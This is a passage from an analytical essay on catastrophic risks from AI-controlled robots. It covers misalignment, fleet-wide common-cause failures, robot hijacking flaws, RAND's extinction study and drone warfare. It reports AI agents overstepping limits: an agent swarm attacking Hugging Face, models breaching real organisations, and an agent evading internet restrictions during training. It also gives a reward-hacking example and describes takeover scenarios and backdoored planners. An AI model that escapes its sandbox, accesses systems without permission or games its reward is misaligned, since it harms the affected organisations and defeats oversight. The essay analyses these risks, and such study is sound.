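Better refusals would help against a stalker or an abusive partner who buys an ordinary robot, but not against an operator who also controls the training, such as an army that commissions its own model. Armed forces can evidently take ground without sending soldiers to it. Recorded Future describes an assault in April 2026 in which Ukraine took a Russian position with unmanned machines alone, and calls it the first of its kind on record in this war.

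The machines in the assault were unmanned, but people may have steered every one of them remotely, and each operator could have refused. The assault is therefore weak support for Alt and colleagues' argument that automation could remove the need for soldiers' consent. To remove that need, a few commanders would have to be able to direct a large force without the cooperation of pilots and technicians.

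### Misalignment

Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on something they can measure, such as a test score. The system may learn to pursue the score itself, or something else that happened to go with a high score during training. Its behaviour looks right as long as this goal and the developers' intentions lead to the same actions. They may lead to different actions when the system meets a new situation or gains new abilities. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward when its camera shows no mess could learn to turn the camera to the wall.

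Some researchers think that this would become more dangerous in a very capable system. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system with a harmless aim and no malice could come into conflict with people because they might turn it off or use materials it needs.

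For a long time, this argument rested on thought experiments. In 2026, several AI agents, language models that can run programs and take many steps by themselves, gained access to real computer systems without permission. OpenAI concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated.

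METR, which evaluates AI systems, then reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

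Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, one of its agents got past internet restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

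The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that capable agents will sometimes cross a boundary to complete a task, and that hundreds can do so together. It is evidence of misalignment in the modest sense that OpenAI did not intend the attack, but not evidence that the agents aimed to hurt anyone or had a lasting goal beyond the test. These were also tests of hacking, so the developers had asked for much of the behaviour. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence about the models' goals, since a model told to break into a practice target may not detect that it has been given a real one by mistake.

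None of these agents had a body, and their behaviour would carry over to robots only if the AI controlling a robot chose its own means to an end, as they did. A vision-language-action model that copies the motions of human operators may have little tendency to do this. The reasoning model that gives it instructions may have more, since it is more like the models behind the agents. The tendency would also have to carry over to physical situations, so that the robot treated a locked door or a limit on its strength as an obstacle to get around. It might not, just as safety training may not transfer from chatbots to robots, as the Physical AI Safety Institute warns.

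The robot would also need the physical skill to act on its plan. A software agent can try thousands of commands with little effort, and its failures may go unnoticed, whereas a robot's owner may see it fall over. Robot models still fail often, so lack of skill is probably the main obstacle today.

A more direct route is for an agent without a body to hijack robots, as a human intruder could. This could happen even if the robots' own models behaved perfectly. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can break into a real company, and the work on the G1 showed that an intruder can take over a humanoid. None of the incidents above combined the two, and an agent that did would still have to make the robots do something useful.

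### Gradual dependence

Robots could also leave people worse off by doing their jobs well, without any malfunction and without anyone choosing the outcome. Suppose a hospital buys robots to move patients, and they are cheaper and gentler than human porters. The hospital stops hiring porters, and the local college closes its training course. Architects design new wards around the robots. Twenty years later, the hospital would have to find and train new staff and rebuild the wards to return to human porters, so it keeps the robots even if its managers no longer like how they work.

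There is some evidence for the early steps. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Wright, which found that robots meant to save labour in the care of older people instead increased the workload of staff and reduced their skills. Recorded Future names shrinking workforces as one reason companies and governments want robots, and a shrinking workforce would also make it harder to hire people back. But neither point shows that anyone has lost the ability to take a task back. The care workers were still there, doing more work than before. Recorded Future also imagines a weapons factory that has to remove 100 humanoids after a security breach. Production stops for weeks and bringing back human workers is expensive, but the company can still do it.

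Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk helps explain how slow changes like these could matter. On the decisive view, an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the action of an AI system far more capable than people. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The trigger may be modest, and a healthier society might have absorbed it, so an investigator who looked only at the trigger would miss most of the cause.

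The disruptions Kasirzadeh has in mind include manipulation, misinformation, surveillance, discrimination and job losses. She thinks the usual separation between these social problems and existential ones is too sharp. As an example of it, she cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in an interview that his worries differed from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's account, even a biased robot could contribute to an existential catastrophe if it were one of many things that destroyed people's trust in institutions.

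Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk as ending in collapse, and dependence on robots could lead to one. A society that has forgotten how to farm or repair power lines by hand is fragile, and the sudden loss of its robots could trigger its collapse. But dependence could also become permanent without any trigger or collapse, which would be disempowerment and fall outside her definition.

Her argument makes it harder to dismiss a failure merely because it is small, but the argument is difficult to test. She discusses what setting a critical threshold would involve but does not say where it lies, and without one almost any social problem could count as a step towards catastrophe. Societies also repair damage, and slow change gives them time to do so. A hospital that notices the shortage of porters, for example, can reopen the training course. The accumulative view holds only if damage builds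 up faster than people repair it, and researchers could measure both rates for particular skills and industries.

### Who, if anyone, intends the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios of "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends the harm rather than by how it happens. Its five categories are omnicide that nobody intends and omnicide intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one on this list. An attack meant to kill only some people still counts as intentional if nearly everyone dies.

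Deaths caused by an error of perception would usually count as unintentional, but not always. If a military drone mistook a civilian aircraft for a bomber and set off a world war, Critch and Tsimerman would attribute the deaths to states, because the war itself involved an intent to kill. In their own, similar story about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and each response provokes a larger one.

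The taxonomy attributes both takeover by an outsider and misuse by an operator to a state, an institution or individuals, depending on who gives the orders, so it doesn't distinguish a thief from a robot's owner. Engineers have to make that distinction because better security keeps out a thief but doesn't stop the owner from misusing the robot.

Misalignment belongs in the AI category if the system intends to kill, and in the unintentional category if people die as a side effect. In Critch and Tsimerman's example, an AI that runs a social media service obtains robots for entertainment and uses one to bribe and intimidate an employee of another company. After a war, AI systems build a fleet of robots to run an economy without people. AI without a body does the planning and uses the robots as tools, as an agent that hijacked them would.

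Gradual dependence most closely matches the unintentional scenario. In it, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and robots then take over most work and eventually politics. Landowners replace farms with solar panels because machines are better customers than people, and most humans starve. The dates look much too early, given how rare humanoid robots still are, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on those dates.

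Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they attach no probabilities to them. Their categories cover every possible omnicide, since somebody either intended it or did not, but this doesn't make any of the stories likely. They also deliberately leave out harms other than killing, except where these lead to it. The taxonomy therefore includes a society that depends on robots and starves, but not one that lives comfortably and can no longer do without them.

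## Could one failure affect many robots at once?

Critch and Tsimerman's stories end with whole fleets of machines, whereas most robot failures that researchers have documented affected one robot at a time. One robot can kill a person, but a failure could threaten a society only if it reached thousands or millions of robots before anyone contained it. That is possible only if the robots have something in common.

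One failure could affect many robots at once because robots usually have a lot in common. A manufacturer trains one model and copies it onto every robot it sells, so a mistake in the model is present in all of them. Several manufacturers may buy the same radio or computer from one supplier. If a cloud service fails, every robot that depends on it loses it at the same moment, and a single update can change the behaviour of every robot that installs it. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University, notes that cloud connections and updates over the internet are now standard for humanoids. Robots can also fail together because they share surroundings, as when a city loses power. Engineers call the failure of many machines from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

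### Why an average failure rate can mislead

Suppose a company operates 1,000 robots, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one robot fails per day. If the failures are independent, meaning that one robot's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 0.001 to the power of 1,000, which is a decimal point followed by 2,999 zeros and a 1. Even the chance of ten or more failures in one day is only roughly one in nine million.

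Now suppose that 1% of each robot's failures come from a shared cause that hits every robot, such as a bad update. The daily chance of that shared failure is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. The fleet still averages one failed robot a day, with 0.99 from independent failures and 0.01 from the shared cause (1,000 robots × 0.00001). But the chance of all 1,000 robots failing on the same day has risen from practically zero to about 1 in 100,000.

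One such fleet would fail completely about once in 274 years. If 1,000 companies had similar fleets, each with its own shared cause of failure, one of the fleets would fail about every 100 days. The chance doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so a million robots with the same figures would also have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing together, but the failure would be a thousand times larger.

The beta factor is reliability engineers' term for the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. A company can't learn it by counting breakdowns, because a fleet with a beta factor of 1% and a fleet with a beta factor of zero would both lose about one robot a day for centuries. It has to look for shared parts instead. The 1% is only an illustration, and the calculation suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker will deliberately choose a shared part if one is within reach.

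### Driverless taxis that stopped together

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence of common-cause failure in everyday use, because each company runs its whole fleet on much the same software. On the evening of 31 March 2026, taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped all over Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and a traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that froze in place instead of pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

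*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some taxis. Police said nobody was injured. They suspected a "system failure" but did not immediately identify which part failed. Coincidence is not a plausible explanation, though, because a hundred unrelated breakdowns in one evening would be about as likely as the improbable cases in the calculation above.

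An outside event can also make many robots fail at once. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put out traffic lights. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat junctions with dead traffic lights as ones where drivers stop and take turns. Many cars froze instead, as they do when they can't process a situation. They made almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads manually.

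Waymo's cars normally send a request to a remote worker when they can't work out how to proceed, but the blackout also produced more requests than the workers could handle. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. One taxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the fire crew on its way to the substation. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this kind of linked failure, in which a safeguard fails for the same reason as the thing it protects. Waymo suspended the service after the mayor demanded it, so people regained control within the day.

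San Francisco had a smaller repeat on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars caught in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A shared weakness can also go unnoticed until conditions expose it in one car. Amazon-owned Zoox recalled all of its vehicles that month after heavy smoke from a fire confused one of them, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* says the recall covered more than a hundred vehicles and describes a similar one by Waymo, after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets.

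Engadget also cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's taxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year. This is consistent with the outages. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once. Driverless cars may save many lives on average even though a whole fleet can fail together.

During the outages, the cars only stopped, as engineers design them to do when something goes wrong. A mass stoppage can still kill people indirectly, for example by delaying ambulances. But the outages are weak evidence that a fleet could attack anyone, because an attack would require someone or something to control the robots.

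### One flaw, many robots

Security researchers have found several flaws that could give an outsider control of many robots at once. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots: a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton. The security company worked with Alias Robotics, whose AI hacking agent did most of the analysis. The most relevant vulnerability was that every lawnmower of that make contained the same login details. From a single mower, the agent reached the manufacturer's server, listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them.

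IOActive adds that the manufacturers left out basic protections rather than made subtle errors. None of the three robots had the encryption, authentication and other safeguards that IOActive recommended to robot makers in 2017. Both security companies sell protection against such flaws, and three products are a small sample. But Fortune (2026) describes a larger case in which one man gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners.

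Unitree is the clearest example among humanoids. The Bluetooth flaw in its G1 humanoid also affected the H1 humanoid and two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that every affected robot contained the same secret key, so anyone who found the key in one robot had it for all of them. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, reports that the people who discovered the flaw called it "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help.

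A demonstration at Geekcon, a hacking event in Shanghai, showed one step of such a process. Researchers from Darknavy, a Chinese security group, took over a humanoid robot with spoken commands. OODA Loop reports that the hijacked robot then used short-range wireless signals to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network. The researchers controlled the second robot within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*.

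Both accounts are second-hand, and one robot infecting another does not show that an infection would spread widely. An infection keeps growing only if each infected robot infects, on average, more than one other, which requires enough vulnerable robots within radio range. A warehouse or laboratory full of identical humanoids might have enough, but a city with a few dozen of them would not.

Darknavy's researchers described their work on Unitree robots at a conference in Hamburg in December 2025. *Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, doesn't mention the infection of a second robot, but it makes the more worrying claim that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service completed a route to full control of any of the company's robots connected to the internet. The summary accompanying the recorded talk limits the claim to the G1. Either way, distance would offer no protection, because the route runs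 through the manufacturer's servers rather than from robot to robot.

Repairs may also be slow. heise online's *39C3* reports that the researchers could steer other people's Unitree G1 robots by radio, and that Unitree said it could fix this vulnerability only in its next generation of hardware. An update therefore can't protect the robots it has already sold. The researchers demonstrated control of individual robots, but heise describes a coordinated network of thousands only as a theoretical possibility.

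### How many robots there are, and who makes them

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes the most widely used robot counts. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives its figures for factories, and *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* gives those for other workplaces and homes. Both are from September 2026. The Waymo figure comes from GSMinfo.

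| Type of robot | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million | In operation in 2025 |
| Consumer robots | Almost 34.2 million | Sold in 2025 |
| Professional service robots, used for work outside factory production | Almost 250,000 | Sold in 2025 |
| Full-size humanoids (over 140 cm) | About 7,000 | Sold in 2025 |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Over 4,000 | In the company's fleet in 2026 |

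The first and last rows count robots that exist now, and the others give a year's sales. The federation's figures for consumer and professional robots come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. The two releases give no number for drones, which is a serious gap because drones are fast and sometimes armed.

Estimates of humanoid sales vary widely. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* explains that the federation's count excludes consumer and military models, and that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of the robots it includes. Heise reports the Darknavy researchers' claim that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s alone. Part of the difference may be that the G1, at about 130 cm tall, is too short for the federation's full-size category. But Activant Capital later put Unitree's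 reported shipments of humanoids and robot dogs combined at just over 37,000, so the researchers' number looks too high.

Very few of these machines could go to a person and seriously hurt them. In 2024, 97% of consumer robots did domestic tasks, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), and the federation recorded only 536 sales of robots that care for people at home. Industrial robots are strong enough to kill, as one did at an Alabama car-parts plant, but most are fixed to the floor and can only hurt someone within reach. The machines that are both powerful and mobile are driverless vehicles, humanoids, larger drones and some of the 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025. Excluding drones, there are probably hundreds of thousands of these. The estimate would rise sharply if it included ordinary cars that can steer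 themselves for short periods and receive updates over the internet.

China accounted for 59% of the industrial robots installed in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of those, so their domestic sales alone were almost a third of the world total. This concentration in one country matters if a government can compel its companies to help it. But it is little evidence that one accidental fault could affect many robots, since two Chinese manufacturers may have no software in common.

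The newest robots are probably concentrated among fewer companies. Heise calls Unitree the market leader in humanoids by number of units, and a driverless taxi fleet has a single operator by definition. Companies that compete on hardware may also depend on the same AI supplier. OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes a humanoid that combines Unitree's H2 Plus body with Nvidia's Isaac GR00T platform. Critics in China worried that it would leak data to the United States and make China dependent on American technology. If many manufacturers adopted the same platform, robots that look quite different could share the same flaw.

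### RAND's warning about a software update

The best-known argument about hostile control of robot fleets comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They call this a possibility rather than a forecast. The scenario depends on two trends coming together.

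The first trend is the spread of robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run a large AI model on board. The second is progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker could use AGI to find a flaw that many robots share. The AGI could then direct the robots, and each robot would work out how to carry out its instructions. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to a disloyal employee, because it would already be inside a home, office or port that its owner had trusted it to enter.

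They set out what different attackers might do at four levels of harm:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threats against leaders, key staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threats against opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
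| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |

The severity of an attack depends on how many robots the attacker can command and how well the attacker can coordinate them. An individual who hijacks one car could commit a murder, but general warfare would require a large part of the country's robots. The table has no row for an AI system acting on its own, although the text says that a misaligned AGI could also carry out the largest attacks.

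Vermeer and colleagues' main example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It would endanger about a million people who live or work nearby and disrupt a third of US container shipping. Recovery could be slow if robots had by then taken over much of the repair work and too few trained people were left to do it. This would be a national disaster, and Vermeer and colleagues focus mostly on US security throughout the paper. They write that the threat may extend to humanity, but they don't describe how such an attack would become global or permanent. They also leave out robots that a hostile state builds for its own army, which may be a more direct danger to other countries.

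The phrase "a software update away" understates how much would still have to change. Most of today's millions of robots are vacuum cleaners and factory arms, and an update cannot change their hardware. They come from many manufacturers, so one update would not reach them all. Many also lack the computing power to run a large model, which Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge would make them less useful to an attacker. Their argument is much stronger for a future in which a few companies have sold millions of capable humanoids, because the hardware would already be in place and software can change overnight. They argue for acting now because designs and standards will be harder to change once the robots are widespread.

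The paper does not estimate probabilities. It says the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly.

### Whether variety and caution would limit the spread

Companies may be able to prevent a failure from spreading by using different hardware and software, keeping robots on separate networks, and releasing each update to a few robots first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong.

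The arithmetic supports this reply. If the company with 1,000 robots divided them into ten groups of 100 with nothing in common, each group would still have a 1-in-100,000 daily chance of failing together. Some group would fail about once in 27 years, roughly ten times as often as the undivided fleet, but each failure would involve only 100 robots. The chance of all ten groups failing on the same day would again be negligible. Variety therefore leaves the average number of robot failures unchanged, but replaces one large failure with several small ones, which people can handle far more easily.

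Dividing robots into groups prevents a shared failure only if the groups have nothing in common, which is difficult to achieve. Unitree's two humanoids and two robot dogs have very different bodies, but they all had the same flaw. Separate networks would have stopped the intrusion that spread from one lawnmower through the manufacturer's server, but they would not have protected the second robot at Geekcon, which was not on a network. A blackout would affect a mixed fleet of driverless cars as badly as a uniform one if every make stopped in the road when it could not determine how to proceed.

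Staged updates work well against mistakes that show up quickly. If the first 1% of robots freeze, the company can cancel the update before the rest receive it. Staging does much less against a weakness that appears only in unusual conditions, such as smoke or floodwater, because the early robots may never encounter them. A planner like the ones that Al Nahian and colleagues tampered with, which behaved normally until someone used a trigger word, would probably pass every stage. An intruder who controlled the update service could skip the stages. Slow updates also leave robots open to attack while they wait for a security repair. Vermeer and colleagues would restrict updates to authorised charging stations with a wired connection, which would make remote hijacking harder but would not catch a bad update from the manufacturer.

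Companies also have good commercial reasons to share parts. One model is cheaper to train and test than ten, and a single repair can fix every robot that uses it. A company with ten models would have to find and fix ten sets of flaws, and might do it badly. The best compromise is probably to share the software that makes robots useful but keep a simple, independent mechanism for stopping them, so that one flaw is less likely to disable both the software and the mechanism.

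Physical differences between robots currently limit a hostile takeover more than any precaution does, because an attacker would need software that could control each kind of robot. This limit would weaken if one foundation model could control many kinds. Several developers are trying to build such a model.

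## Could robots kill everyone, or take control without doing so?

An attacker who controlled many kinds of robot through one shared model would still need a way to threaten humanity as a whole. The robots could help kill everyone, or they could help someone or something take control while people stay alive. RAND studied the first possibility in its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Critics of the report reply that taking control would be much easier and could lead to extinction.

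### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's warning about hijacked robots, describes the extinction study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because, they reasoned, people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute this, so they looked for one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try, and they did not count catastrophes that left survivors.

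The nuclear case gave the most reassuring result. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of them. The warheads could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. But less ash might still be enough to starve everyone.

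According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* recently examined 17 threats to health and found that two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, have "extinction potential" this century. It expects a nuclear war to cause famine in every region. This conclusion is gloomier than Vermeer's, but the two are closer than they sound, because the journal calls the likelihood of both dangers low and Vermeer says only that humanity would probably survive.

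RAND also considered how an AI could cause a nuclear war. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might break into nuclear systems. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports RAND's view that strict safeguards currently prevent this, but that this could change if an AI were given a role in launch decisions or broke into the systems. Robots would add little to this risk, since RAND expects an AI to reach nuclear systems through software.

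The team found disease harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. It judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help the pathogens spread quickly around the world. Vermeer's article therefore calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, is more cautious. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

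The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, which last for hundreds or thousands of years. Deliberately releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this malicious geoengineering a "true extinction threat", but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

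Vermeer points out that the quantity is smaller than the mass of plastic made each year. World industry could therefore physically produce the gases, but the operation would be hard to hide from international monitors because it would be on something like the scale of the plastics industry.

The hypothesis therefore held, but only narrowly. RAND's team found one method that could physically kill everyone, but no clear role for AI in it. AI might help with another method, but the outcome was uncertain. The team also warns that an attacker might combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Humanity might therefore not survive a series of catastrophes, even if it could survive each one separately.

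### The people who would be left

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 820,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people alive. Vermeer puts the number at "more than 800,000" and thinks that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

If a disease killed all but one in 10,000 people, and the deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million would have 100 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have one. They would have to find food and other survivors while the systems they relied on stopped working. Humanity would survive the disease itself, but its recovery would depend on whether enough of these people could form a community.

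The calculation also assumes that everyone catches the disease. Suppose 1% of people never do, because they live somewhere remote or cut themselves off in time. That leaves 82 million people unexposed, plus about 812,000 who were exposed and lived, or almost 83 million in total. A deadlier disease could kill at most those 812,000 as well. The 82 million would still be alive, many of them in whole communities with families, tools and food stores.

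To cause extinction, an attacker would have to reach isolated communities too. Vermeer calls these communities the key limitation on the disease scenario, since people would inevitably isolate themselves once they understood what was happening.

This is where robots matter most. RAND's team wrote that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to carry out an attack with a pathogen. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI could hire people or persuade them to help. That objection is a good one for the early stages, when helpers may not know what the work is for, but it fails at the end, when most potential helpers would be dead, ill or in hiding. Even if the AI had protected a few helpers, it would still have to kill them after everyone else.

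Robots sent to find the survivors would have to cross seas and mountains, find people in hiding, and overcome them nearly everywhere on Earth. If they killed 99% of the 83 million, about 830,000 people would remain. A second, equally thorough search would leave 8,300, still enough for recovery by Vermeer's estimate. It would take a third search to bring the number below 100. Each search would probably be harder than the last, because the easiest people to find would already be dead and the robots would be wearing out.

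No robot today comes close to doing this. The Apollo 2 humanoid, for example, carried a watering can across a room this summer. One reader of the Observatory's article argued that drones may already be good enough for parts of a biological attack, and that RAND overestimates how much more development robots need. Even if that is right about spreading a disease, drones that can fly over a populated area are still far from being able to hunt down the last inhabitants of a mountain range.

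### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team used the three cases to identify four capabilities that an AI would need to cause extinction. The first two columns below summarise the team's reasoning, and the third applies it to robots.

| Capability | Why the AI would need it | What capable robots would change |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | None of the three scenarios could happen by accident | Nothing directly |
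| Control of key physical systems | It would have to command weapons or factories | Robots could operate equipment that software alone can't reach |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Preparations would need help and secrecy | The AI would need fewer helpers, but people might notice the robots |
| The ability to operate without people | Collapse would come before the last survivors died | Robots could maintain the machines and pursue the survivors |

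Vermeer says an AI's attempt to cause human extinction would fail if it lacked any of the four capabilities. If so, denying an AI one of them would be enough, and people wouldn't need a perfect defence against every weapon. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The objective is the weakest requirement on the list, because a person could supply it. RAND writes of "an actor" seeking extinction, and according to the Los Angeles Times, people rather than an autonomous AI oversaw and carried out the attack in RAND's pathogen scenario. Extinction might also happen without that objective, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story in which solar panels gradually replace farms. RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be deliberate applies to the three kinds of attack it studied, which did not include slow displacement.

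The remaining capability, operating without people, may be the hardest for an AI to acquire. RAND's team expected the infrastructure AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died. Unless robots could keep it running, an AI that attacked humanity would probably lose electricity long before it reached the last survivors.

### Killing by direct force

Robots could also kill people directly, rather than through a disease or a nuclear bomb. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, include a "global drone war" among the routes to catastrophe that people fear. Such a war would use lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator.

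Weapons that can engage targets without an operator already exist. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 such systems in deployment. It also cites a United Nations report suggesting that a Turkish-made drone autonomously attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya. In May 2021, Israel used a swarm of drones that coordinated with one another to find and strike targets in Gaza.

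Maas and colleagues considered whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least one million deaths, in several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. That is far short of extinction, at about one person in 8,200, but they still thought these weapons were unlikely to kill that many people in the near future.

They doubted that terrorists could expand an attack globally or prepare one that large unnoticed. States have the resources, but they also have other weapons. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that drones could inflict 100,000 casualties for about $40 million, assuming each drone costs $100, half succeed, and delivery doubles the cost. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing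 weapons of mass destruction, but easier to obtain because they need no closely controlled materials.

Their other main reason for doubt was limited supply, but the figures they used are out of date. They relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine's defence ministry has since said that it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024. Maas and colleagues did foresee that a war between well-matched opponents could transform production. They also noted that the civilian industry, which sold around five million consumer drones in 2020, could make catastrophic attacks possible if it switched entirely to weapons. Limited manufacturing capacity is therefore no longer a reason to rule out a million deaths.

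Range and endurance are better reasons for doubt. The cheap drones that armies use in the largest numbers run on small batteries and usually fly for only minutes, so somebody has to launch them fairly close to the target. Drones that can fly a thousand kilometres exist, but they are much bigger and more expensive, and armies mostly send them against fixed targets such as power stations. Making drones smaller doesn't solve the problem, because Maas and colleagues expect insect-sized machines to have too little power and carrying capacity for much beyond reconnaissance. Larger weapons would let each drone kill more people, but then the supply of those weapons would become the limit.

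Most attack drones still have a human pilot, and defenders can jam their signals or shoot them down. A campaign that killed a million people would need launch sites near the victims in several parts of the world, and the attacker would have to protect and resupply those sites. An army that had already conquered a territory could carry out such a campaign against the people living there. Maas and colleagues therefore name genocide and mass repression as cases that need more research, along with the use of drones to carry weapons of mass destruction. They also think drones could cause wider harm by damaging critical infrastructure, although an attacker would not need autonomous weapons for that.

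Drones alone could not come close to causing extinction. If half of them succeed, as Aguirre assumes, killing 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion drones. The consumer industry was expected to sell 9.6 million a year by 2030, and making enough at that rate would take about 1,700 years. The people who make, charge and launch the drones would also be among the targets. An AI that ran its own factories could build them faster, but it would then already have a robot economy, a much greater change than the drones.

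Alexey Turchin, whom Maas and colleagues cite, thinks drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if drones became extremely cheap while defences lagged behind, armed forces adopted them as a strategic weapon for attack, and more advanced AI was slow to arrive. Even then, he doubts that swarms would threaten humanity's existence, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

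Maas and colleagues think combining AI with nuclear weapons is considerably more dangerous than autonomous weapons alone. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Broad and Metz interviewed, would worry much more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. A virus copies itself inside the people it infects, whereas someone has to build every drone.

### Winning control with few deaths

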